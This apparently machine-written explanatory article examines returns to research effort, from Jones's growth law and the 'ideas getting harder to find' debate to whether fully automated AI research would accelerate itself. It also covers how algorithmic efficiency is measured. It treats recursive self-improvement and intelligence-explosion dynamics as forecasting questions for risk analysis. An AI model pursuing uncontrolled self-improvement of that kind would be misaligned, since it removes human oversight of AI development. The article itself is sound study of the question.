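# Returns to research effort in AI software: how much progress each doubling of research buys, and whether automated research would speed itself up

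## What are returns to research, and why might ideas get harder to find?

Returns to research effort measure how much technical progress follows from an increase in research. Economists developed the concept to explain the growth of whole economies, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to AI software. Software here means everything that improves AI systems apart from more computing hardware: model architecture, training methods, data preparation and the underlying code.

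Progress in AI software usually appears as a gain in algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, if last year's version of a chess app needed ten seconds on a phone to find a move of a certain quality, and this year's version needs five seconds on the same phone, the app's algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces gains of this kind in Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024, including a sudden jump in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks.

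AI developers use computing power to train models for release (training compute), test research ideas (experimental compute) and run finished models (inference compute). Training has two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of data, most of it text. Post-training then shapes what the model can do, using methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Better software can reduce the computing power needed for any of this. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines hardware and software into one quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its stock of chips and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute.

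### From constant growth to Jones's law

A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet code once someone has written it. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) uses this example to explain why income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. Growth theorists therefore wanted to know whether a constant number of researchers produces steady percentage growth in that stock.

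The best-known models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, assumed that it does. In all of them the growth rate of the economy is proportional to the amount of research. A country that permanently doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, spells out the awkward consequence: populations grow, so the number of researchers grows, so economic growth ought to keep accelerating. It has not. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, with far more people doing research at the end of that period than at the start. Jones (1995) argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts the early models, and proposed a modified version of Romer's. Its core is a law of motion for A:

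growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

A can stand for any measure of efficiency, such as the productivity of an economy, the density of a computer chip or the algorithmic efficiency of AI software. R is research input at a given moment. The constant θ only sets the scale.

The difficulty parameter, β, sets how quickly further percentage gains get harder as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research effort can produce. The reduction is only 13% if β is 0.2, but 87.5% if β is 3. If β is 0, further gains don't get harder, and if λ is also 1, the model is Romer's.

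The parallelism parameter, λ, describes how the pace of research changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

Some authors write the same law for the absolute gain in A instead of the percentage gain, with an exponent φ = 1 − β on A. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, so past discoveries make the next unit of progress easier to find, even though the next one per cent gets harder. Absolute gains get harder only when β is greater than 1.

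The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. To see what it means, suppose that research input and efficiency each grow at a constant rate, which economists call a balanced growth path. The left side of Jones's law is then constant, so on the right side the drag from A^(−β) must exactly cancel the push from R^λ. That happens only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of R. Rearranging,

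r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

So r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. This holds regardless of the timing of the research if λ is 1, and it holds when research grows steadily if λ is below 1. In the simplest model of fully automated AI research, progress with a fixed stock of computers speeds itself up only if r exceeds 1.

### Eighteen times the researchers

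The standard evidence that β is above zero comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity would stay flat over time if the early growth models were right, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that it fell in almost every case they examined.

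A longer working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the method. Laboratories buy equipment and materials as well as people's time, so the economists count an "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the average income of highly educated workers. This measure has the advantage of giving less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less. The economists applied the same method to computer chips, four crops, new drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, several thousand company records, and the US economy as a whole.

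Chips are the most striking example of ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35% a year, a regularity known as Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start.

The paper's growth rates suggest that chip research was not close to exhaustion. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while chip density kept growing at a steady 35%, so research input must have been rising by 6.8% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled more than twenty times. Firms needed only about 15% more research effort to sustain the same pace through each successive doubling of density.

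Jones's law also gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if chip firms had held their research effort at its 1971 level. With β at 0.2, growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and density would have risen around a thousandfold instead of around three-millionfold. Constant effort would still have produced new ideas, even though they were getting harder to find.

Returns to research look much lower in the US economy. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) has stayed roughly level or declined. Epoch AI estimates that the 2020 paper implies an r of about 0.32, and its own replication gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling research raises productivity by a quarter, and doubling productivity takes almost nine times the research.

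The table compares some of the working paper's cases, with r calculated as 1/β because the paper assumes that λ is 1.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Company sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
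| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet r is more than ten times higher in chips. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips grew so quickly that firms expanded their research at an exceptional rate, and the faster a field expands its research, the faster it uses up the easy discoveries. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore reflect rapid growth in research as much as a lack of discoveries to be made. We can learn about r only by comparing the fall with the progress made over the same period.

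On a balanced growth path, r is the ratio of two growth rates, so the study's assumption that λ is 1 doesn't affect it. A lower λ would lower β proportionally and leave r unchanged. But r depends heavily on whose research is counted. For chips, the working paper's industry-wide alternatives range from an 8-fold to a 26-fold rise in research, which would give an r of 7.3 and 4.6 respectively. Counting only Intel, which did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and then grew enormously, gives a 347-fold rise and an r of 2.6.

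### What the critics dispute

Hardly anyone disputes that constant percentage progress takes ever more research, but people disagree about what this pattern means. Clancy finds few exceptions in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate. One, from the working paper itself, is cotton when the count includes research on crop protection. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the company-level analysis in work published by the OECD and found research productivity falling by 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% a year in China.

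Some objections concern the word "harder". Clancy gives the example of US corn between 1980 and 2008, when agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Ideas got harder to find if progress is measured by percentage growth, which slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, but not if it is measured in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, makes the same objection about chips. It counts 25 doublings of density since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added some 32 million times as many transistors as the first, and it hardly seems surprising that this took 25 times as many researchers.

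Both points are fair criticisms of the title, and the study partly concedes them, saying that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate in some ways. Neither point changes r. Under Jones's law, constant research adds a constant number of bushels when β is exactly 1, and a β of 0.2 for chips already implies that each researcher adds more and more transistors in absolute terms. The corn example is more useful as a warning about data. Clancy's simplified version implies a β of 1, while the working paper, which counts research on corn seed specifically and finds that it increased 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, gives 7.2.

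Another criticism is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Clancy cites Alexey Guzey and Eric Rischel, who argue that breeders may struggle to produce a faster horse, but somebody invents the car. Growth theorists formalised a similar idea in the late 1990s. In their models, a larger population develops more product lines, so the number of researchers per line stays constant, as does the growth rate. Jones's 1998 paper shows that this result holds only if the number of product lines increases exactly in proportion to population. If it increases more slowly, growth again accelerates with population; if it increases faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth.

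Bloom and colleagues also tried to answer the objection with data. Companies can switch to new products when old ones stop being profitable, and medicine has moved through successive types of treatment, yet research productivity fell in both cases. In the samples based on company sales, it fell at between 78% and 88% of firms. This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, because sales and profits also depend on things unrelated to research, such as entry into a larger market. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research aimed at entirely new products might be as productive as ever if the whole increase in research had gone into refining existing ones, but they know of no growth model in which a growing economy would behave that way.

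Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the original study compares each period's research with the same period's growth, as if discoveries took effect at once and lasted for ever. In agriculture, research takes decades to reach its full effect, and its results then wear out as pests evolve and newer varieties take over. Much of the research only prevents yields from falling. In models with this kind of decay, a constant amount of research eventually produces no growth, even though researchers are as productive as before. Alston and Pardey's own series shows growth per unit of research falling 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the original study's figure, but they deny that this shows researchers have become less productive.

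The disagreement matters less for estimating r than it seems. In the models that Alston and Pardey favour, each one per cent increase in the stock of usable knowledge raises productivity by a constant percentage, called the elasticity. When research grows at a constant rate, the knowledge stock grows at the same rate, so the elasticity equals the growth rate of productivity divided by that of research, which is r. If research stops growing, progress slows but continues under Jones's law, whereas it stops in a model with decaying knowledge. How much this difference matters for AI software depends on how quickly its discoveries go out of date, and the agricultural record offers little guidance on that.

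The usual explanation for a positive β is "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones. Klüppel and Knott's *Are ideas being fished out?* is the most direct challenge to this explanation. It tested whether US firms produce less new knowledge as existing knowledge accumulates. Firms with more existing knowledge produced more new knowledge, and the highest research productivity achieved by any firm rose over time. A general decline from year to year remained after Klüppel and Knott accounted for knowledge and research labour, so they concluded that fishing out could not explain it.

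In Jones's notation, new knowledge that increases with old knowledge corresponds to a positive φ, or a β below 1. This is compatible with percentage gains getting harder, and it would easily fit the figures for chips. It is much harder to reconcile with the US-wide figure, since a β of 3 means a φ of −2. The company-level estimates of β in the 2017 working paper run from 0.9 to 1.8, near the border of 1, so the two sets of firm data may disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, are on the same side of the argument as Klüppel and Knott.

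If discoveries are not running out, something else has made research less productive. Clancy lists some possible causes: companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and scientists may be chasing citations. A β estimated from historical growth rates includes the effects of all these as well as any real exhaustion of ideas. The US figure of 0.32 may therefore reflect how Americans organised their research as much as how many discoveries were left to make, and an r based on it could be too low for research that people or machines organise differently.

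## When does automated AI research speed itself up?

In Jones's law, research input R rises with the number of researchers, whatever happens to A. If AI systems did the research instead, better AI software would let the same computers do more of it, so R would depend on A. Progress would then speed up if the additional research outweighed the growing difficulty of further gains, and slow down if it didn't.

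### From Jones's law to the threshold

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the amount of research they do per unit of computing power, measured for instance in hours of work by a human researcher. In Epoch AI's version of the argument, total research input is then the stock of computers, c, multiplied by A:

R = c · A

Substituting this into Jones's law gives

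growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (c · A)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c are constant, only the last term can change the growth rate. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down, and if they are equal, A grows exponentially. Because r is λ divided by β, growth speeds up exactly when r is greater than 1.

Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes further gains harder, which divides the pace by 2^β. Google DeepMind uses the same model in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and concludes that self-sustaining acceleration is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

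*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the same substitution but uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A when the law describes absolute gains. The threshold is 1 in both notations, but other values differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 in the notation used here and 1.5 in Ord's.

The derivation makes three assumptions:

- AI does every part of the research. If people still do some of it, there is a further condition on how fast AI takes over their tasks.
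- Cognitive labour is the only input. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds the same threshold if labour can easily replace computing power for experiments, and a stricter one if it can't.
- r stays constant, although it must eventually fall as AI software approaches its limits.

A one-time purchase of computers raises c, which makes research faster but doesn't move the threshold. Steady growth in hardware, however, keeps progress from fading when r is below 1. Efficiency eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times the rate of hardware, which means it grows as fast as hardware if r is 0.5 and four times as fast if r is 0.8. Assuming fixed hardware therefore makes for a demanding test. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption by adding feedback from other fields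 of research and from economic growth that pays for more research.

### How long each doubling takes

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

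Now suppose the work increases by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The second doubling takes a month and a half, and the third just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so all of them together take no more than eight months. The returns parameter, r, is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. It would be 1 if the work doubled each time.

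Under Jones's law, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If β is 1, then λ equals r and the factor is 2^(1−r). Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

- If r is 2, the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole infinite series takes two years.
- If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and the series takes almost eight years.
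- If r is 1, every doubling takes a year.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes more than 22 years.

Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but exaggerates the acceleration when r is above 1. An r of 2 then requires a λ of 2, but duplicated work should keep λ below 1. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1, which makes the factor 2^(1/r − 1). A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a median λ of 0.3 to allow for duplication and for the researchers' need for computing power. The table shows how much the choice of λ affects the acceleration.

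| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if β = 1 | If λ = 1 | If λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.23 |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With an r of 2, each doubling could take 50% less time than the last, or only 10% less.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI software takes one month to double when full automation arrives. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months before progress becomes much slower. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

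### Why the equation reaches infinity

When r is above 1 in the equation, A doubles infinitely many times in a finite period, so it becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord describes a 1985 example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research behind it. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Computers become infinitely fast after four years. Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing difficulty of research, but the infinity arises in the same way.

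Similar equations have produced failed predictions. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted world population over two thousand years with a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a fixed date. Their fit put that date at Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. One reason is that A probably has an upper limit. Another is that each round of improvement takes time. In the equation, every tiny gain feeds back into research immediately, but in practice a developer has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. If every round took at least a month, at most twelve would fit into a year, and each would add a finite amount. A could become infinite only if the rounds shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite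 time.

This doesn't rule out acceleration. A system that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be accelerating, but would remain finite if the pattern continued. An r above 1 is a reason to expect accelerating progress while the model's assumptions hold. The date on which the equation reaches infinity is a sign that those assumptions must fail before then.

Training time is the most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still increase its effective size tenfold. Davidson and Houlden add this to their simulation by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of efficiency. Their results barely change.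 Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, after which growth might continue at a high but steady rate.

### The jump at automation and what follows it

Automation could make research much faster even if r is below 1, because it would add a lot of labour at once. Davidson and Houlden therefore separate the initial speed-up from the returns parameter and from how far AI software is from its limits. They define full automation as when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies cognitive labour by 900, but they estimate software progress would become only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

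One of Davidson and Houlden's calculations gives a 15-fold speed-up. Making every researcher think 30 times faster speeds up progress about 5.5-fold, because computing power for experiments stays fixed. Employing 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they also duplicate each other's work. In a survey, five AI researchers' answers suggested a 10-fold speed-up when they were asked about the total effect, and 28-fold when they were asked about separate sources of speed-up and the answers were combined. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. The estimate is mostly judgement, since nobody has observed a research team whose labour suddenly increased 900-fold.

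Progress after the jump depends on r, which Davidson and Houlden put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about 11 days. If r then stayed at 0.6 and λ at 0.3, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, but software would still double about 12 times in the first year, three times the recent rate.

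If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 3% less time than the last. The pace would double again only after 20 doublings, which would take less than six months but make the software a million times more efficient. It's hard to believe that r would stay constant that long, so Davidson and Houlden make it fall as the software improves. In their simulations, AI makes more than three years' worth of progress within one year about 60% of the time, and more than ten years' worth about 20% of the time. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

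Automation may also arrive gradually, which would spread the initial speed-up over several years. Progress would accelerate throughout that period even if r were below 1, because AI would be taking over a growing share of the work. Acceleration during partial automation is therefore weak evidence that r exceeds 1. A better test would be whether progress kept accelerating after AI had taken over nearly all the research and the supply of computers had stopped growing.

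### Cheaper training and cheaper running

The equation R = c · A works only if A measures how much research a finished model does with a given amount of inference compute. If a developer halves the inference compute needed for an hour of research, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Halving the compute needed for training does not directly increase that number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that earlier estimates of r for this feedback loop used training efficiency, and Epoch AI itself warns that r = 1 is not an exact threshold for such data.

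Training that uses less compute can still help indirectly, since a better training method may produce a smaller model with the same ability. Suppose a developer keeps model size in proportion to the amount of training data, following one well-known scaling rule. A model half the size, trained on half the data, needs a quarter as much compute to train and half as much to run. In this case, a fourfold gain in training efficiency produces only a twofold gain in running efficiency.

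Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, which uses training data, is about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden put the gain in running efficiency at between twofold and fourfold. With a twofold gain, the r that matters for the feedback loop would be only 0.7. They settle on about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques that let finished models run on less compute, such as removing unneeded parameters or storing numbers less precisely.

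Tadepalli's version of the condition makes the correction explicit. Let A stand for training efficiency, and suppose that each 1% increase in A raises running efficiency by η%. The AI workforce then grows in proportion to A^η, and progress accelerates only if

λη/β > 1, or equivalently r > 1/η

If η is 0.5, as in the example of the smaller model, an r estimated from training data has to exceed 2.

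The limited direct evidence points more toward acceleration. Eth and Davidson report OpenAI's measurements of running and training efficiency in image recognition. The computing power needed to run a system at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so running efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The computing power needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. These results would put η close to 1, but they cover only one task from an early period of modern AI.

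Developers can also use better training methods to make models more capable instead of cheaper. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency and using the gain to improve capability helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. They base this estimate on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With two doublings, η would be 2 and the threshold for training data would fall to 0.5.

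Tadepalli criticises the idea that enough weaker researchers can always replace a better one. That idea implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats the ability to do new research tasks separately from efficiency at tasks that AI can already do. Ord similarly argues that a model in which only efficiency improves describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

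The threshold for an r estimated from training data could be from about 0.5 to 2, depending on how developers use their gains. The image-recognition estimate of 1.4 falls inside that range, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether automated research would accelerate.

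## How is progress in AI software measured?

Any estimate of the returns parameter, r, requires the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. This rate is hard to measure because a new AI model usually combines better software with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more training data and more computing power.

Researchers separate software's contribution from other sources of AI progress in two main ways. One is to fix a level of performance and track how much computing power it takes to reach it over time. The other is to fit a formula to the performance of many models, estimate how much of the improvement came from larger models and more data, and attribute the remainder to software.

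Some papers report the result as a halving time, some as a multiple per year and some in natural-log units. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. A year contains 12 ÷ 8.4 = 1.43 such periods, so efficiency rises 2^1.43 = 2.7-fold a year. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99, so efficiency grows by 0.99 log units a year.

Log units are the right ones for calculating r. Progress of 10-fold a year is 2.3 natural log units, and 2.7-fold is 0.99. For the same growth in research, the faster rate would therefore make r only 2.3 times as large, not almost four times (10 divided by 2.7).

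### Fixing a level of performance

The 44-fold fall in training compute for image recognition, mentioned in the last section, comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. Their standard was AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They rebuilt later open-source models and recorded how much computing power each needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The computing power required halved every 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold efficiency gain a year.

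An experiment like this requires little guesswork, because the people who train the models know how much computing power they used. But the measured rate of progress depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown also compared translation systems, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). A 2017 system matched the performance of one from 2014 with 61 times less computing power, a gain of almost fourfold a year.

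*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The amount of training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the gain from better methods depends on the size of the training run.

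Outside researchers can't afford to retrain the largest models, so they rely on models that companies have released. They choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it and plot their training compute against their release dates. Usually only a few models qualify, and the results are erratic. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method at ten levels of capability and found annual efficiency gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

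They also give an example of how badly the method can go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used about a fifth of the training compute. That gap reflects a real difference between the two companies rather than a month of progress. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

### Fitting a scaling law

When developers train larger models on more data, pretraining loss falls along a fairly predictable curve known as a scaling law. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used this regularity in 2022 to measure software progress in image recognition, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later did the same for language models. In simplified form, their scaling law is

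loss = a/N^x + b/D^y

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. To include software, they assume that better methods work like a larger model and a larger dataset. A model with N parameters, trained t years after the starting date, performs as if it had N · e^(g_N · t) parameters, and its data count for more in the same way, at a rate g_D. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the two rates add up:

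growth rate of A = g_N + g_D

Suppose the fitted law implies that a model of a certain size, trained on a certain amount of text with 2018 methods, would have a loss of 3.5. A 2020 model with the same size and data has a loss of 3.2. If 2018 methods would have needed six times the computing power to reach 3.2, software improved sixfold in two years.

Economists measure total factor productivity in much the same way, by subtracting the contribution of added labour and capital from economic growth and crediting the remainder to productivity. In both fields, the weakness is that the remainder includes everything the researchers left out or measured badly. If developers switch to cleaner training text, for instance, the improvement appears as better software. That fits the broad definition of software used here, but researchers can't tell from the remainder whether the gain came from the data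 or the algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computing power needed for image recognition halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown found a much longer halving time of 16 months on the same collection of photographs, but that figure is within the interval.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231. Each model had a result on one of three tests of text prediction, two made from Wikipedia articles and one from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Together, the ten versions that predicted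 best give a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

These results imply that software improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The researchers warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold directly. Model size, data and software all improved together, so the formula can easily attribute gains from one to another. It also assumes that every developer has equally good software on any given date. Anson Ho, a lead author, later accepted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this assumption is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

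### From predicting text to completing tasks

Predicting Wikipedia articles is very different from what people now use AI for, and the 8.4-month estimate leaves out post-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a more practical measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

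To turn this into a rate of software progress, Whitfill and colleagues needed to know how much the time horizon lengthens when training compute increases and the software stays the same. They looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose developers trained several sizes with nearly identical methods. Within each family, 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

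A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 log units a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives annual growth in effective compute of 2.6 log units. Larger training runs account for about half of that. The rest is software progress, which Whitfill and colleagues put at 1.27 log units, or about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

The estimate also depends heavily on the period measured. Tadepalli uses METR's later finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and an estimate that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. With those numbers, the same equation gives software progress of about 16-fold a year. This calculation is rough because the figure of 0.454 comes from two model families released in 2024 and may not hold for newer ones. But it suggests that software progress has been faster in recent years than the 3.5-fold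 estimate implies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizons mostly concern software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, solved this problem by linking benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. They assume that

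score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it scores 73% when the slope is 1 and 95% when the slope is 3. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without assuming anything about how capability changes with time or training compute.

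The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year.

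The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). Its score is 11% higher than GPT-5's, but that doesn't make it 11% more capable, just as 22°C is not 10% hotter than 20°C. For the same reason, the index's percentage growth can't be used in the formula for r.

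Researchers can interpret differences between scores by converting them into computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points, or 4.5 points per doubling. The 16-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would then correspond to 12 times as much effective compute, from hardware and software together.

Ho, Denain and colleagues isolated the contribution of software using three families of Llama models. Within these families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each log unit of training compute. Among the best models of their time, capability at a given level of training compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 log units a year, or about sixfold progress. The scale used to measure capability doesn't affect this result, since changing it would multiply both numbers by the same factor.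 However, the estimate depends heavily on which models are used. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score, 170, but its software engineering score of 164 was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Either skill could matter more for automated AI research than the overall score. Still, the overall score doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the overall index with one made from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

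### Why the estimates differ

In his 2026 essay, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates. His best guess was that progress in all training software, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

| Source | Measure of performance | Halving time, months | Gain per year | Log units per year |
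|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition | 16 | 1.7-fold | 0.5 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image recognition | 9 | 2.5-fold | 0.9 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction | 8.4 | 2.7-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 6.6 | 3.5-fold | 1.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks | 4.7 | 6-fold | 1.8 |
| Anson Ho | Overall judgement | 3.6 | 10-fold | 2.3 |

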